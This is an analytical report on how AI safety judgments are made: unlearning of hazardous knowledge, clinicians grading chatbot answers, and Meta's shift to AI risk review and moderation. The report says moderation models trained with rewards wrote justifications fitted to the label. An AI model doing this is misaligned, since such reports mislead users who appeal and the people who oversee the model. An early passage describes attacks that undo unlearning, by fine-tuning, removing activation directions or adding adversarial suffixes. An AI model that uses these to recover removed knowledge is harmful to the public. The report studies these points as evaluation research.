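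The mistake may be harder to find than to fix. A company can record every question that its filter blocks and show the list to a virologist, but an unlearned model gives a worse answer and leaves no such list. A student who gets five virology questions right instead of ten sees no refusal to appeal against. Gandikota and colleagues warn that someone could use their method to remove legitimate knowledge without users noticing. The same could happen by accident, so a developer should have specialists test the model on both the target subject and those close to it.

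The boundary may restrict ordinary users more than attackers. Kale and Harris cite research which found that further training, or removing certain directions from the model's activations, can undo most of RMU's effect. Both methods require access to the model's internals. Someone with the weights and some skill may recover the dangerous knowledge, while a student who uses the same model for homework goes without introductory virology.

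The case for unlearning is stronger when a company doesn't release the model's weights. Li and colleagues tested an automated attack that searches for a string of odd words to add to a question. The attack took fewer than 50 steps to get an answer from the original model, but the RMU model still produced gibberish after 2,500. They tried only one question from biology and one from computer security, so the result is only a promising sign.

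Li and colleagues suggest that companies give the unlearned model to the public and the original to approved users, such as virologists and security professionals. Verified researchers would keep access to the knowledge they need, and a mistake about what to remove would do less damage. But the company would still have to guard the original, which still contains everything the company tried to remove.

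## Clinicians and other professionals as judges of harmful AI answers

It takes professional judgment to decide whether a chatbot has given a harmful reply to somebody who wants to stop taking antidepressants, because such replies have no answer key, unlike WMDP's multiple-choice questions. The UK AI Security Institute and OpenAI have both asked clinicians and other professionals to make such judgments.

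### A filter for personal advice

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. In the experiment, 2,302 people in Britain talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes, most of them about their health, career or relationships. The researchers wanted to catch harmful advice before a participant saw it. Professionals would have had to read along with nearly 770 hours of conversation, so the researchers trained a classifier to do it.

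Nine advisers, including doctors, therapists and life coaches, worked out what counted as harm. In focus groups, they wrote grading guides for medicine, mental health, relationships and careers, and drafted example situations for each level of harm from 0 (insignificant) to 4 (severe). Harm meant departing from good professional practice and risking physical or psychological injury. The advisers also listed topics people were likely to ask about, such as stopping prescribed medication. GPT-4 then used this material to write thousands of questions, with answers at each level of harm.

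Two professionals independently graded each of the 6,707 examples. If their grades differed by more than one level, a third expert graded the example without seeing the first two grades, and the third grade was final. The classifier learned to predict the final grade, so the professionals' reasons affected it only through the guides that the graders followed.

The graders often disagreed. Cohen's kappa (0 = chance agreement, 1 = perfect agreement) was 0.35 for medicine, 0.25 for careers, 0.23 for relationships and 0.11 for mental health. Many of the disagreements were probably small, because the researchers discarded only 423 examples for having widely spread grades. But they also ignored the grades of professionals whose own kappa was below 0.21, which may have removed many of the mental health graders, since the average in that field was lower. A low kappa doesn't show whether a grader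 was careless or noticed something her colleagues missed.

After training, Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, picked the exact level 70% of the time. The experiment needed only a yes-or-no decision, so the researchers also trained a version to separate levels 0 and 1 from levels 3 and 4, leaving out level 2.

| Model | Accuracy, harmless or harmful |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, prompted | 77% |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 93% |
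| Llama-3.1-8B, trained on the professionals' grades | 96% |

The grades raised the small model's accuracy by 19 points, but it got only about 13 more of the 440 test examples right than GPT-4o did. A developer who prompted a large model instead would have done nearly as well on this test. The test was easier than real use because it left out the middle of the scale and the examples that had divided the professionals most. Real advice can fall in the middle, and these accuracies don't show how any of the models would handle it.

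During the experiment, GPT-4o wrote a new answer whenever the classifier flagged one. The researchers later reviewed the flagged answers and judged that 0.09% of all GPT-4o's messages were potentially harmful. Without the classifier, 22 participants would have seen at least one of these messages. The true numbers could be higher, because the researchers reviewed only flagged answers. The participants were members of the general public, not people in a crisis, and each had one short conversation.

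### What OpenAI asked of clinicians

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes a larger effort covering more dangerous conversations, which involved psychosis and mania, suicide and self-harm, or emotional reliance on the chatbot. OpenAI has a network of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists who have practised in 60 countries, and more than 170 of them contributed. They wrote ideal answers, analysed and rated different models' answers, and gave general advice.

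OpenAI wrote the definitions itself, in detailed guides it calls taxonomies, and had outside experts review them. Clinicians could object to its definition of unhealthy reliance, for example, but they were responding to one the company had already written.

| Subject | Fall in undesired answers, rated by clinicians | Answers that met OpenAI's taxonomy, automated test | Estimated fall in non-compliant answers, real use |
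|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 39% (677 answers) | 27% before, 92% after | 65% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 52% (630) | 77% before, 91% after | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 42% (507) | 50% before, 97% after | About 80% |

OpenAI advertised the improvement as 65% to 80%, a range from the last column. That column and the automated test both measure how well the model follows OpenAI's taxonomies, which the company also used to teach it. If a taxonomy omits something that matters to patients, the model can score well without improving on it. The clinicians' ratings are therefore better evidence, and they show a smaller but still substantial gain.

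The columns aren't directly comparable, though, because the clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, while the other two columns compare it with an earlier version of GPT-5. OpenAI could check whether the automated test is too generous by having clinicians grade a sample of the same answers.

An ordinary request may look different if the same person talked about suicide in an earlier conversation, and rating single answers cannot settle how to handle this. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes short notes that the system keeps for a limited time about earlier signs of danger. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised on when to create a note, how much earlier conversation to consider and how long the note should affect answers. The company reports a 39% improvement in safe responses on its tests of suicide and self-harm risk spread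 across several conversations. A developer writing a policy prompt to judge one message at a time might never think to ask how long a warning sign should count.

### What a disagreement rate implies

OpenAI's clinicians agreed 71% to 77% of the time on whether an answer was desirable. An agreement rate like 74% can arise in two very different ways.

Suppose that every answer has a correct label, and that each clinician independently finds it with probability *p*. Two clinicians agree when both are right or both are wrong:

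agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

Agreement of 74% then means *p* is about 0.85. A perfect classifier would match any one clinician on only 85% of the answers, so a developer who saw 85% might wrongly conclude that the classifier needed work. Asking more people would remedy this, since the majority of three such clinicians would be right about 94% of the time.

Now suppose that clinicians all agree about some answers and are evenly split on the rest. Two clinicians picked at random would agree on half of the divisive answers, so 52% of all answers would have to be divisive to produce 74% agreement (1 − 0.52/2 = 0.74). Asking a hundred more clinicians wouldn't settle those answers, because the majority label would still depend on who happened to be on the panel.

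The agreement rate can't show which of these is closer to the truth. Some of the agreement is also due to chance. Two clinicians who each approved 80% of answers at random would agree 68% of the time. OpenAI does not give the approval rate. To learn what kind of disagreement there is, a developer needs several ratings of each answer and the raters' reasons.

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists trained together for 90 minutes, then rated 360 chatbot answers to invented mental health messages. They scored each answer from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including empathy and the severity of potential harm. The researchers measured reliability as the share of the variation in scores that came from real differences between the answers. It ranged from 9% to 30% across the eight qualities, below the usual minimum of 40%.

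In interviews, the psychiatrists described different ways of judging answers. Psychiatrist A first asked whether an answer could hurt someone, and generally passed it if not. Psychiatrist B worried that a safe but cold answer would make a person close the chat and never seek help. Psychiatrist C stressed culture and how little a chatbot knows about the user's life.

The psychiatrists disagreed most sharply over whether an answer made the chatbot's limits clear. C gave a high score only if the answer explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. A was satisfied if the answer did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. A gave 170 answers a score of 4, and C gave 163 of those a 2. Averaging the two scores gives a 3, which reflects neither psychiatrist's standard.

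Jafari and colleagues conclude that more raters or better averaging can't resolve such disagreements. The evidence supports them on this quality, but a developer could still reduce the disagreement by splitting the label. Anyone can check whether an answer states that it comes from an AI. The company can decide separately, and openly, whether every answer should do so. This is prescriptive annotation, and raters would agree because the company had chosen between A and C.

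The reliability figures probably also overstate how divided the psychiatrists were. The researchers had picked them for their different backgrounds. If most answers were of similar quality, even small differences of opinion would account for much of the variation. The average deviation was about half a point. It was largest for answers that risked reinforcing hallucinations (0.602) or supporting suicidal thoughts (0.598) and smallest for those about ADHD (0.461), so the psychiatrists differed somewhat more where a mistake could be most dangerous.

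Clinicians can agree much better in other settings. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), clinicians judged, for example, whether chatbots guided a user to human care. Their reliability was about 0.77, and adding GPT-4o as another rater barely changed it (0.76). The measures and tasks differ too much to compare this result directly with that of the three psychiatrists, but it is a good reason not to dismiss all clinical judgment as subjective.

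Clinicians can also pass on part of their judgment in writing. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), psychologists and psychiatrists helped write criteria for judging AI answers to people with symptoms of psychosis. Raters who were not specialists reached substantial agreement using these criteria. The researchers don't yet know whether clinicians would have given the same labels, and they plan to use expert raters next.

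### Criteria that change during grading

A study by Jafari and colleagues suggests that experts can't easily state their judgment as a rule for others to apply. Psychiatrists rated the severity of a possible harm separately from its likelihood, but the two scores were almost perfectly aligned (a correlation of 0.91). They had apparently formed one overall impression of the risk and entered it twice. A rule that combined severity and likelihood would therefore not match how they decided, even though it would look like their reasoning on paper.

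Experts may also change a rule as they apply it. The term for this, "criteria drift", comes from an experiment in *Who Validates the Validators?*, in which nine people who build products with language models tested a tool for checking a model's output. The model had to extract names and other entities from 100 tweets, a far simpler task than judging harm.

Five of the nine still revised their criteria while grading. Two had required every extracted item to be a proper noun, but after seeing more output they decided it was enough for most items to be. Another hadn't considered whether "#Nike" should count as a name until it appeared, and said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

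Two participants meant different things by the same rule, no hashtags. One wanted the model to ignore anything written as a hashtag, while the other wanted it to extract "Nike" without the symbol. The tool generated the same test for both, which matched only the second person's grades. One participant also gave bad grades to some output they didn't think was bad, to stay consistent with earlier grades, which would have raised agreement and lowered validity.

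An experiment with nine developers sorting tweets can't show how often a psychiatrist's criteria would drift, but suicide risk is probably no easier to define in advance than hashtags. The experiment also gives some support to using AI to draft criteria, because eight of the nine developers were pleasantly surprised by how well the model's suggestions matched what they wanted. The drafts helped them start, and they learned what to change by grading.

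### Rulings before rules

If experts discover their criteria by judging cases, a team can collect their rulings first and write the rule afterwards. *PolicyCraft* (2024) presents a website for doing this in a group. Members discuss and vote on whether a case should be allowed, regardless of the current policy. They use the cases to criticise the policy, revise it or propose a new one. *PolicyCraft* illustrates the process with a university class and suggests that local communities could use it to refine rules on services such as UberX. Neither example involves the kind of harm that a clinician or an investigator would judge.

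The same steps would be easy to try on self-harm. Three clinicians could each rule on 60 chatbot answers and explain each ruling in a sentence. A person or a model would then draft a rule and list the answers where it conflicts with the clinicians' rulings. For each conflict, the clinicians would change either the rule or their ruling. The team could keep the cases in a small repository to test any new wording and help settle similar cases later.

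This would show the difference between psychiatrists A and C before averaging hid it. It would also find some errors that Cisco's search misses, because a clinician could object to a label that every model agreed on. The method's weakness is that it depends on which cases are chosen. If none of the 60 answers involves an eating disorder, the clinicians may never think to write an exception for one.

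### Harms without a category

Fixed categories also limit what raters can report. In *Just a Strange Pic*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues showed 637 people 1,000 AI-generated pictures with their prompts. The researchers required no special knowledge and recruited raters to vary in age, gender and ethnicity. The raters scored how harmful each picture was to themselves and to others, and marked harms such as bias, sexual content and violence. They also left 5,372 optional comments.

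Many comments described things the categories did not cover. Raters were frightened by distorted faces, red paint that looked like blood, and a child hanging from a rail or roof who might fall. They mentioned fear more than any other emotion, 233 times. Nearly half of these mentions concerned violent pictures, but the next largest group concerned pictures rated harmless.

A company might reasonably treat a frightening face as a badly drawn picture rather than a safety problem. The picture of the child on the roof is a better candidate for a new category because it could make a dangerous act look normal, even though nobody in it is violent. A specialist in child safety could help decide whether to add the category, but she would first have to learn that such pictures exist, and she couldn't learn that from a form with only fixed categories.

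The comments are a source of ideas rather than a measure of how common each harm is, because a third of the raters left none, while 90 people left more than 20 each. The finding that feelings about purity shaped people's judgments also relied on GPT-4o to tag the comments. In a test on Reddit posts that people had already tagged, GPT-4o found only 20% of those about purity.

### What specialists in five fields want

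Most specialists who deal with online harm would welcome more automation, with some conditions. *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders* (Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues, 2026) reports on six-hour workshops with 43 experts from 15 countries. The table lists some of the main hopes and concerns in each field.

| Field | What they want | What concerns them |
|---|---|---|
| Child safety | Tools that find abuse images and spare reviewers the worst of them | Hotlines, companies and police share data poorly |
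| Elections | Reliable information about where content came from | False claims are too subtle for full automation |
| Hate and harassment | Moderation that understands culture, coded language and neglected languages | Companies may dismiss the people who handle unclear cases |
| Scams | Help with tracing messages, networks and payments | Banks, phone companies and police each work separately |
| Violent extremism | Help with creating and testing messages against propaganda | Monitoring and persuading people raises privacy and human rights questions |

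One expert on hate speech explained how automation could lead a company to undervalue its specialists. Software would handle the obvious abuse, leaving people to study coded insults that need context. An executive looking at the figures would see cheap computers catching the worst material and expensive people deliberating over what might be a harmless poem. The people would be easy to fire, even though the software couldn't do their work.

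Simple cases are also useful to moderators. Another participant used to want software to make 95% of the simple decisions, but admitted, "I really like hitting the ban button easily." Simple cases give new moderators practice, and discussing them helps a team keep its standards consistent. A company that automates all of them may later have nobody trained for the hard ones.

Google ran the workshops in its own offices and invited the participants, who knew it was involved. They may therefore have been more favourable to AI, or more polite about it, than their colleagues. Language models have also improved greatly since the workshops ended in January 2025, which weakens some of the doubts about subtle cases but not the worry about who gets fired.

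### What it costs to ask

Grading answers takes less time than one might expect. In *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025), people reviewed 1,000 conversations, each with ten possible answers, in about 80 to 170 hours, or half a minute to a minute per answer. At that pace, two graders for each of the 6,707 advice examples would need 110 to 220 hours in total. If professionals charged $200 an hour, the grading would cost roughly $22,000 to $45,000, excluding adjudication and management.

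An AI company can easily afford that, but the owner of a small app probably can't. She could instead pay three clinicians perhaps $1,500 to $3,000 in total to grade 300 answers, which would take about 8 to 15 hours of work altogether. That would be too few examples to train a good classifier, but enough to show whether a prompted one was making frequent mistakes. At the faster pace, though, each clinician would have only about half a minute per answer, which is very little time to judge whether it might endanger somebody.

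For some harms, the work is also distressing. Software can do the first screening of abuse images, but testing a model's safeguards exposes people to distressing material in a new way. A child safety expert at the workshops described having to think like an offender to write the prompts, and then seeing what the model produced. Paying for more expert judgment in this field would mean asking more people to do this work.

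A company's choice of experts also matters. If most of OpenAI's panel had shared psychiatrist C's views, ChatGPT might now remind distressed users in every answer that it isn't a professional. B might reply that such reminders drive people away. Patients could help to settle this, since they know how each kind of answer feels when they are in distress, but the graders in both OpenAI's project and the advice experiment were professionals.

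A developer who receives a finished set of labels usually can't tell whose standard they reflect. Jafari and colleagues released the three psychiatrists' ratings along with the answers, so anyone who trains a model on them can see where the psychiatrists disagreed and decide how to handle it.

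## Meta hands risk review and content enforcement to AI

While OpenAI was asking clinicians to judge more of its models' answers, Meta began automating two kinds of human review. The first was risk review, in which people examine a planned product before launch for ways it could hurt someone. The second was content review, in which people decide whether a post breaks the rules.

### A questionnaire for new products

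For years, Meta's risk assessors had to approve an update before it could go out to billions of users. They asked, for example, whether it could harm minors or spread toxic content. NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (May 2025) reported from internal documents that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of these reviews. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and, in most cases, receive an "instant decision" from an AI system, with a list of risks and requirements. The team would then confirm that it had met the requirements. People would still review some projects, such as those with new risks, but no longer by default.

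Meta replied that it was automating only "low-risk decisions" and auditing the results, and that people still handled novel and complex issues. But the documents showed that Meta was considering automation for AI safety, risks to young people, and violent or false content. Deciding that a project is low-risk takes judgment, and under the new process the product team often makes that decision. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told NPR that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that Meta evaluates them partly on how fast they launch products. He said some earlier self-assessments had become box-checking exercises.

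A questionnaire works best for risks its author has thought of. Suppose a team builds a feature that suggests new contacts, and a question on the form is whether the feature collects more data about children. The team truthfully answers no. An assessor who had seen groomers exploit an earlier feature might instead ask whether the new one would introduce adults to children they would otherwise never have met.

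There is a good case for automating part of this work. Michel Protti, who oversees compliance and privacy for Meta's products, says the company conducts tens of thousands of reviews a year, and experts often spent hours gathering information and filling in standard forms. In *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* (2026), he writes that AI can now check a product against privacy laws worldwide while engineers are still writing the code, and keep checking after launch.

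Protti also says that AI usually makes a first pass and experts double-check it. That is hard to reconcile with an instant decision unless the experts check only some of the results. Suppose AI decides 27,000 reviews a year and makes a dangerous mistake in one of every 1,000. Auditors who examine a random 5% of the reviews would see one or two of the 27 mistakes.

In October 2025 Meta cut jobs in its risk organisation. *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs* (Shibu, 2025) quotes a memo in which Protti wrote, "We don't need as many roles in some areas as we once did." He did not say how many jobs were cut. *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push* (The Week, 2025), drawing on the *New York Times*, reports that most of those leaving had reviewed projects for privacy and integrity risks.

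### From products to posts

In March 2026, Meta announced that more advanced AI would take over much of its content enforcement over the next few years, and that it would rely less on outside contractors (Meta, 2026). It promised to switch only where AI consistently did better than its current methods. According to *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), experts will still write the policies, train and test the systems, and make the most serious decisions, such as final rulings on appeals over disabled accounts.

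Meta said that in early results the new systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes, and stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no team had caught. They also recognised a stolen account from a login in a new place, a changed password and an edited profile, each of which would look harmless to a reviewer by itself. Software is well suited to combining such clues, and hardly anyone disputes that stealing an account is harmful.

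heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026) summarises a June *Financial Times* report that language models had replaced half of all requests for human review at Meta, and that the company aimed to replace nine in ten for certain types of content by the end of the year. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* gives the target as more than 90% and dates the replacement of half the requests to 2025, before Meta announced the new systems. Meta may have automated the easy decisions first. In May 2025 it said it was using language models to take posts out of reviewers' queues when it was "highly confident" they broke no rules.

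Sources told the *Financial Times* that Meta wanted to save billions of dollars to help pay for its investments in AI. Meta denied this and said the reason was quality, citing its figures from tests since March, which showed 13% fewer mistakes and 10% more violations found.

Meta repeated those figures in November, when unnamed employees told the *Guardian* that the change was a mess. Accounts of that story differ on how much the "skeleton teams" had shrunk. *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) says that layoffs cut some groups by half or two-thirds, while Harrison Dupré writes that some teams kept half or two-thirds of their staff. A team of 30 would have 10 to 15 people left by the first account and 15 to 20 by the second.

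| Subject | Meta | Employees | What neither has published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 13% fewer mistakes and 10% more violations found, on average | The systems remove posts that should stay up | How Meta defined a mistake, and who set the correct labels |
| Languages | The systems cover languages spoken by 98% of people online | They miss nuance, especially outside English | Test results for each language |
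| Experts | They write policy and take the gravest decisions | Meta is trying to "gut" its human reviewers | Which teams shrank, and by how much |
| Appeals | Users can appeal | It is much harder to reach someone who can help | How many appeals about posts a person reads |

The employees' accounts can't establish an error rate, because they describe particular failures and people tend to contact insiders when something has gone wrong. Some of the trouble may come from the layoffs rather than the models. According to The Straits Times' *Fear and anger brew inside Meta amid AI frenzy* (2026), Meta cut about 8,000 jobs across the company in the spring and moved another 7,000 employees.

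### What 13% fewer mistakes could mean

If Meta counted both wrongful removals and missed violations as mistakes, its two figures partly measure the same thing, because each additional violation the system finds is one fewer missed. The numbers below are invented but fit both of Meta's claims.

| | Human reviewers | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Violations removed | 900 | 990 |
| Violations missed | 600 | 510 |
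| Harmless posts removed | 100 | 100 |
| All mistakes | 700 | 610 |

The AI finds 10% more violations and makes 13% fewer mistakes, yet it removes as many harmless posts as people did. Meta's statement refers to mistakes made "when enforcing against violating content", which suggests Meta counted only wrongful removals. If so, the AI would have removed 87 harmless posts where people removed 100, a real improvement for users.

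Even then, there could be more wrongful removals. If the AI's removals were 13% less likely to be wrong but it removed twice as many posts, wrongful removals would rise by 74%. This might help explain why employees see more mistakes while Meta measures a lower error rate. Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks online censorship, recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, about six times as many per month. But the group may have become better known, and its totals don't show which takedowns were wrong or whether AI made them.

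The average can hide differences between policies, as it can between languages. If the 60% improvement on sexual solicitation is comparable with the overall 13%, some other policies must have improved by less than 13%, and a few may have got worse.

Someone also had to decide the correct answer for each test post. Meta doesn't directly explain who did, but says it compares AI's decisions with those of its "most experienced reviewers" before using a system. If those reviewers set the labels, the test measures whether the AI agrees with them, not whether the decisions are valid. For example, under the old "shaheed" rule, removing the complaint about the road would have counted as correct. The models also learned partly from reviewers' past decisions on appeals, according to heise online, so they may share some of the reviewers' mistakes.

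Meta does publish some accuracy data. Its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) introduced a worldwide measure of "enforcement precision", but this is separate from the comparison between AI and people. The enforcement report in *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) covers the second half of 2025, so it can't show what happened after the March announcement.

### What reviewers notice

Reviewers apply rules and also find out where they fail. Suppose drug dealers start to use a new emoji. A reviewer sees it in several odd posts, asks a colleague what it means and tells her manager, who passes it to the people who write policy. They decide whether it counts as an offer to sell drugs and add their decision to the guidelines. Reviewers can also pass on a post that a rule bans although nobody can say whom it would hurt, or a complaint that many users make when they appeal against the same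 kind of removal, if a reviewer realises that they have a point. Willner learned enough as a moderator to write Facebook's first detailed rules, and Cisco's constitution for harassment grew out of its reviewers' rulings on hard cases.

This feedback was probably never very good at Meta. Many reviewers worked for contractors, far from the policy team and under pressure to decide quickly. Meta also did not always fix the problems it heard about. It kept its "shaheed" rule for years after it knew the rule was wrong for many uses of the word.

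Automation may well improve the detection of slang. Meta says its new systems can adapt to changing code words and emoji, and software can detect a term spreading across millions of posts when each reviewer would see only a few. Automation is less likely to identify posts that the rules don't fit. A puzzled reviewer can ask for help, but a model told to choose between "remove" and "keep" will choose one. Engineers could add a third option for posts the rule doesn't fit and send those posts to the policy writers. Adding the option would take little work, but someone would have to read the posts.

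Meta has introduced an AI assistant that helps users see why the company removed a post and how they can appeal, so more people may complain. Those complaints could help Meta find faulty rules. But if software also decides the appeals, it may restore one post after another without anyone asking why the rule keeps producing the same mistake.

Communication can also fail at the policy writers' end. One employee told the *Guardian* that they had repeatedly tried to contact certain teams about a problem before learning that those teams no longer existed. Meta says it plans to strengthen its team of specialists in applying the rules, which could repair some of this damage if the specialists have time to read unusual cases.

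### Learning from 61 examples

Meta's researchers have also found ways to train a moderation model with far fewer human labels. According to PPC Land, a marketing trade publication, the usual process starts with a policy team labeling several hundred examples to set the standard. Reviewers then train for about two months before they can label reliably. Going from a few hundred labels to several thousand takes months and costs about ten times as much.

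Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, tried reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and receives rewards for good answers. The model makes several attempts at labelling the same post, and a program gives each attempt a reward, r. The training then favours attempts that did better than the group:

advantage of an attempt = (its r − average r) / standard deviation of r

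Suppose a right label scores 1 and a wrong one 0, and the model gets two of four attempts right. The average and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the right attempts have an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. Training makes the right answers more likely. If all four attempts are right, or all four are wrong, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the label, so it learns most from posts it labels correctly only some of the time.

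Across three moderation tasks, models trained in this way on a few hundred examples often matched models trained to copy tens of thousands of labels. In one experiment, researchers ran the original model several times on each of 677 labelled examples. It was always right on 540, always wrong on 76 and inconsistent on 61. Training on only the 61 inconsistent examples worked about as well as conventional training on roughly a hundred times as much data. Leaving out the 76 that the model always got wrong improved the results, perhaps because their labels were confusing to train on.

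A company could therefore save a great deal of expert time by paying experts to label only the 61, which it can find without labels because the model is inconsistent on them. But without labels it can't tell the 76 from the 540, since the model is consistent on both. Some of the 76 may have been mislabelled or impossible to judge. Others may have been cases the model confidently misclassified, which a policy writer would badly want to see. Leaving such cases out of training makes sense, as long as somebody reads them first.

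With so few labels, each one also matters more. One mistake is 1.6% of a set of 61 labels but only 0.005% of a set of 20,000. This is a reason to have a few specialists label carefully, rather than hire a crowd and hope its errors average out, as a company might once have done.

Meta's method reduces the number of labels needed to build a classifier, but not the number needed to test whether it works in a given language, such as Arabic. To estimate a precision of about 90% to within three percentage points, a company needs roughly 400 labelled flags. Doing this for one policy in each of 50 languages takes about 20,000.

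Liu and colleagues also found that when they rewarded only correct labels, the models' written reasoning shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50 and often became empty. Adding rewards for length, format and reasoning that followed written criteria made the models more accurate. But models also tended to write justifications to suit the label instead of reasoning from the post. A user who receives such an explanation might appeal against a reason that had little to do with the removal.

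### Chatbot rules that senior staff approved

People can also approve terrible rules. In August 2025 Reuters revealed that Meta's internal standards allowed its chatbots to hold romantic or sensual conversations with children. Senior staff, including the company's chief ethicist, had approved the standards. *Does Meta Care About User Safety?*, by the privacy advocacy group EPIC, notes that Meta changed the limits only after news outlets reported on the chatbots' conversations.

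This is a strong counterexample to the idea that human approval keeps a definition safe. The people who approved the standards were senior staff, not contractors with seconds to judge a post, but seniority does not give someone practical knowledge of a harm. An investigator who had worked on grooming cases would recognise romantic talk as a way adults prepare children for abuse.

AI might have done better here. A model asked to compare the draft with Meta's own child safety rules could plausibly have flagged the conflict within seconds, which is the sort of early check Protti describes. EPIC argues, however, that AI can't overcome flawed policies. AI may help if its task is to find dangers in a proposed rule, but it would have passed these chatbots if its task were to confirm that they followed the approved rules.

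### The Oversight Board's review

Meta's Oversight Board has mostly welcomed the change in enforcement, with conditions. A week after Meta's announcement, the Board's four co-chairs (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues) listed possible benefits in *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*. AI could remove fewer posts by mistake, explain decisions better, find more violations than people could and improve moderation in languages that companies have neglected. It could also spare reviewers some of the worst material.

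They warned that AI systems still handle sarcasm, humour and coded language poorly, and can be biased or produce false information. They also worried that the systems might not keep up with a fast-moving crisis, when mistakes can be most dangerous. They asked Meta to publish test results showing how the models perform in different cultures and conflict zones, and to run regular audits based on actual performance.

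On October 1, 2026, the Oversight Board opened a study of how companies should use language models for moderation. The study will draw on early, confidential access to Meta's new system, according to the Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026). The Board asked the public how these models compare with older classifiers and human reviewers, when a person should review a case, and how outsiders could audit the results. CyberWell (2026), the group that had defended the "shaheed" ban, responded with concerns about context and about weak enforcement against popular accounts that repeatedly spread hatred.

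By early December the Board had not published its report. The Board's access may let it learn how Meta defined a mistake and who chose the correct labels, though confidentiality could limit how much it can make public.
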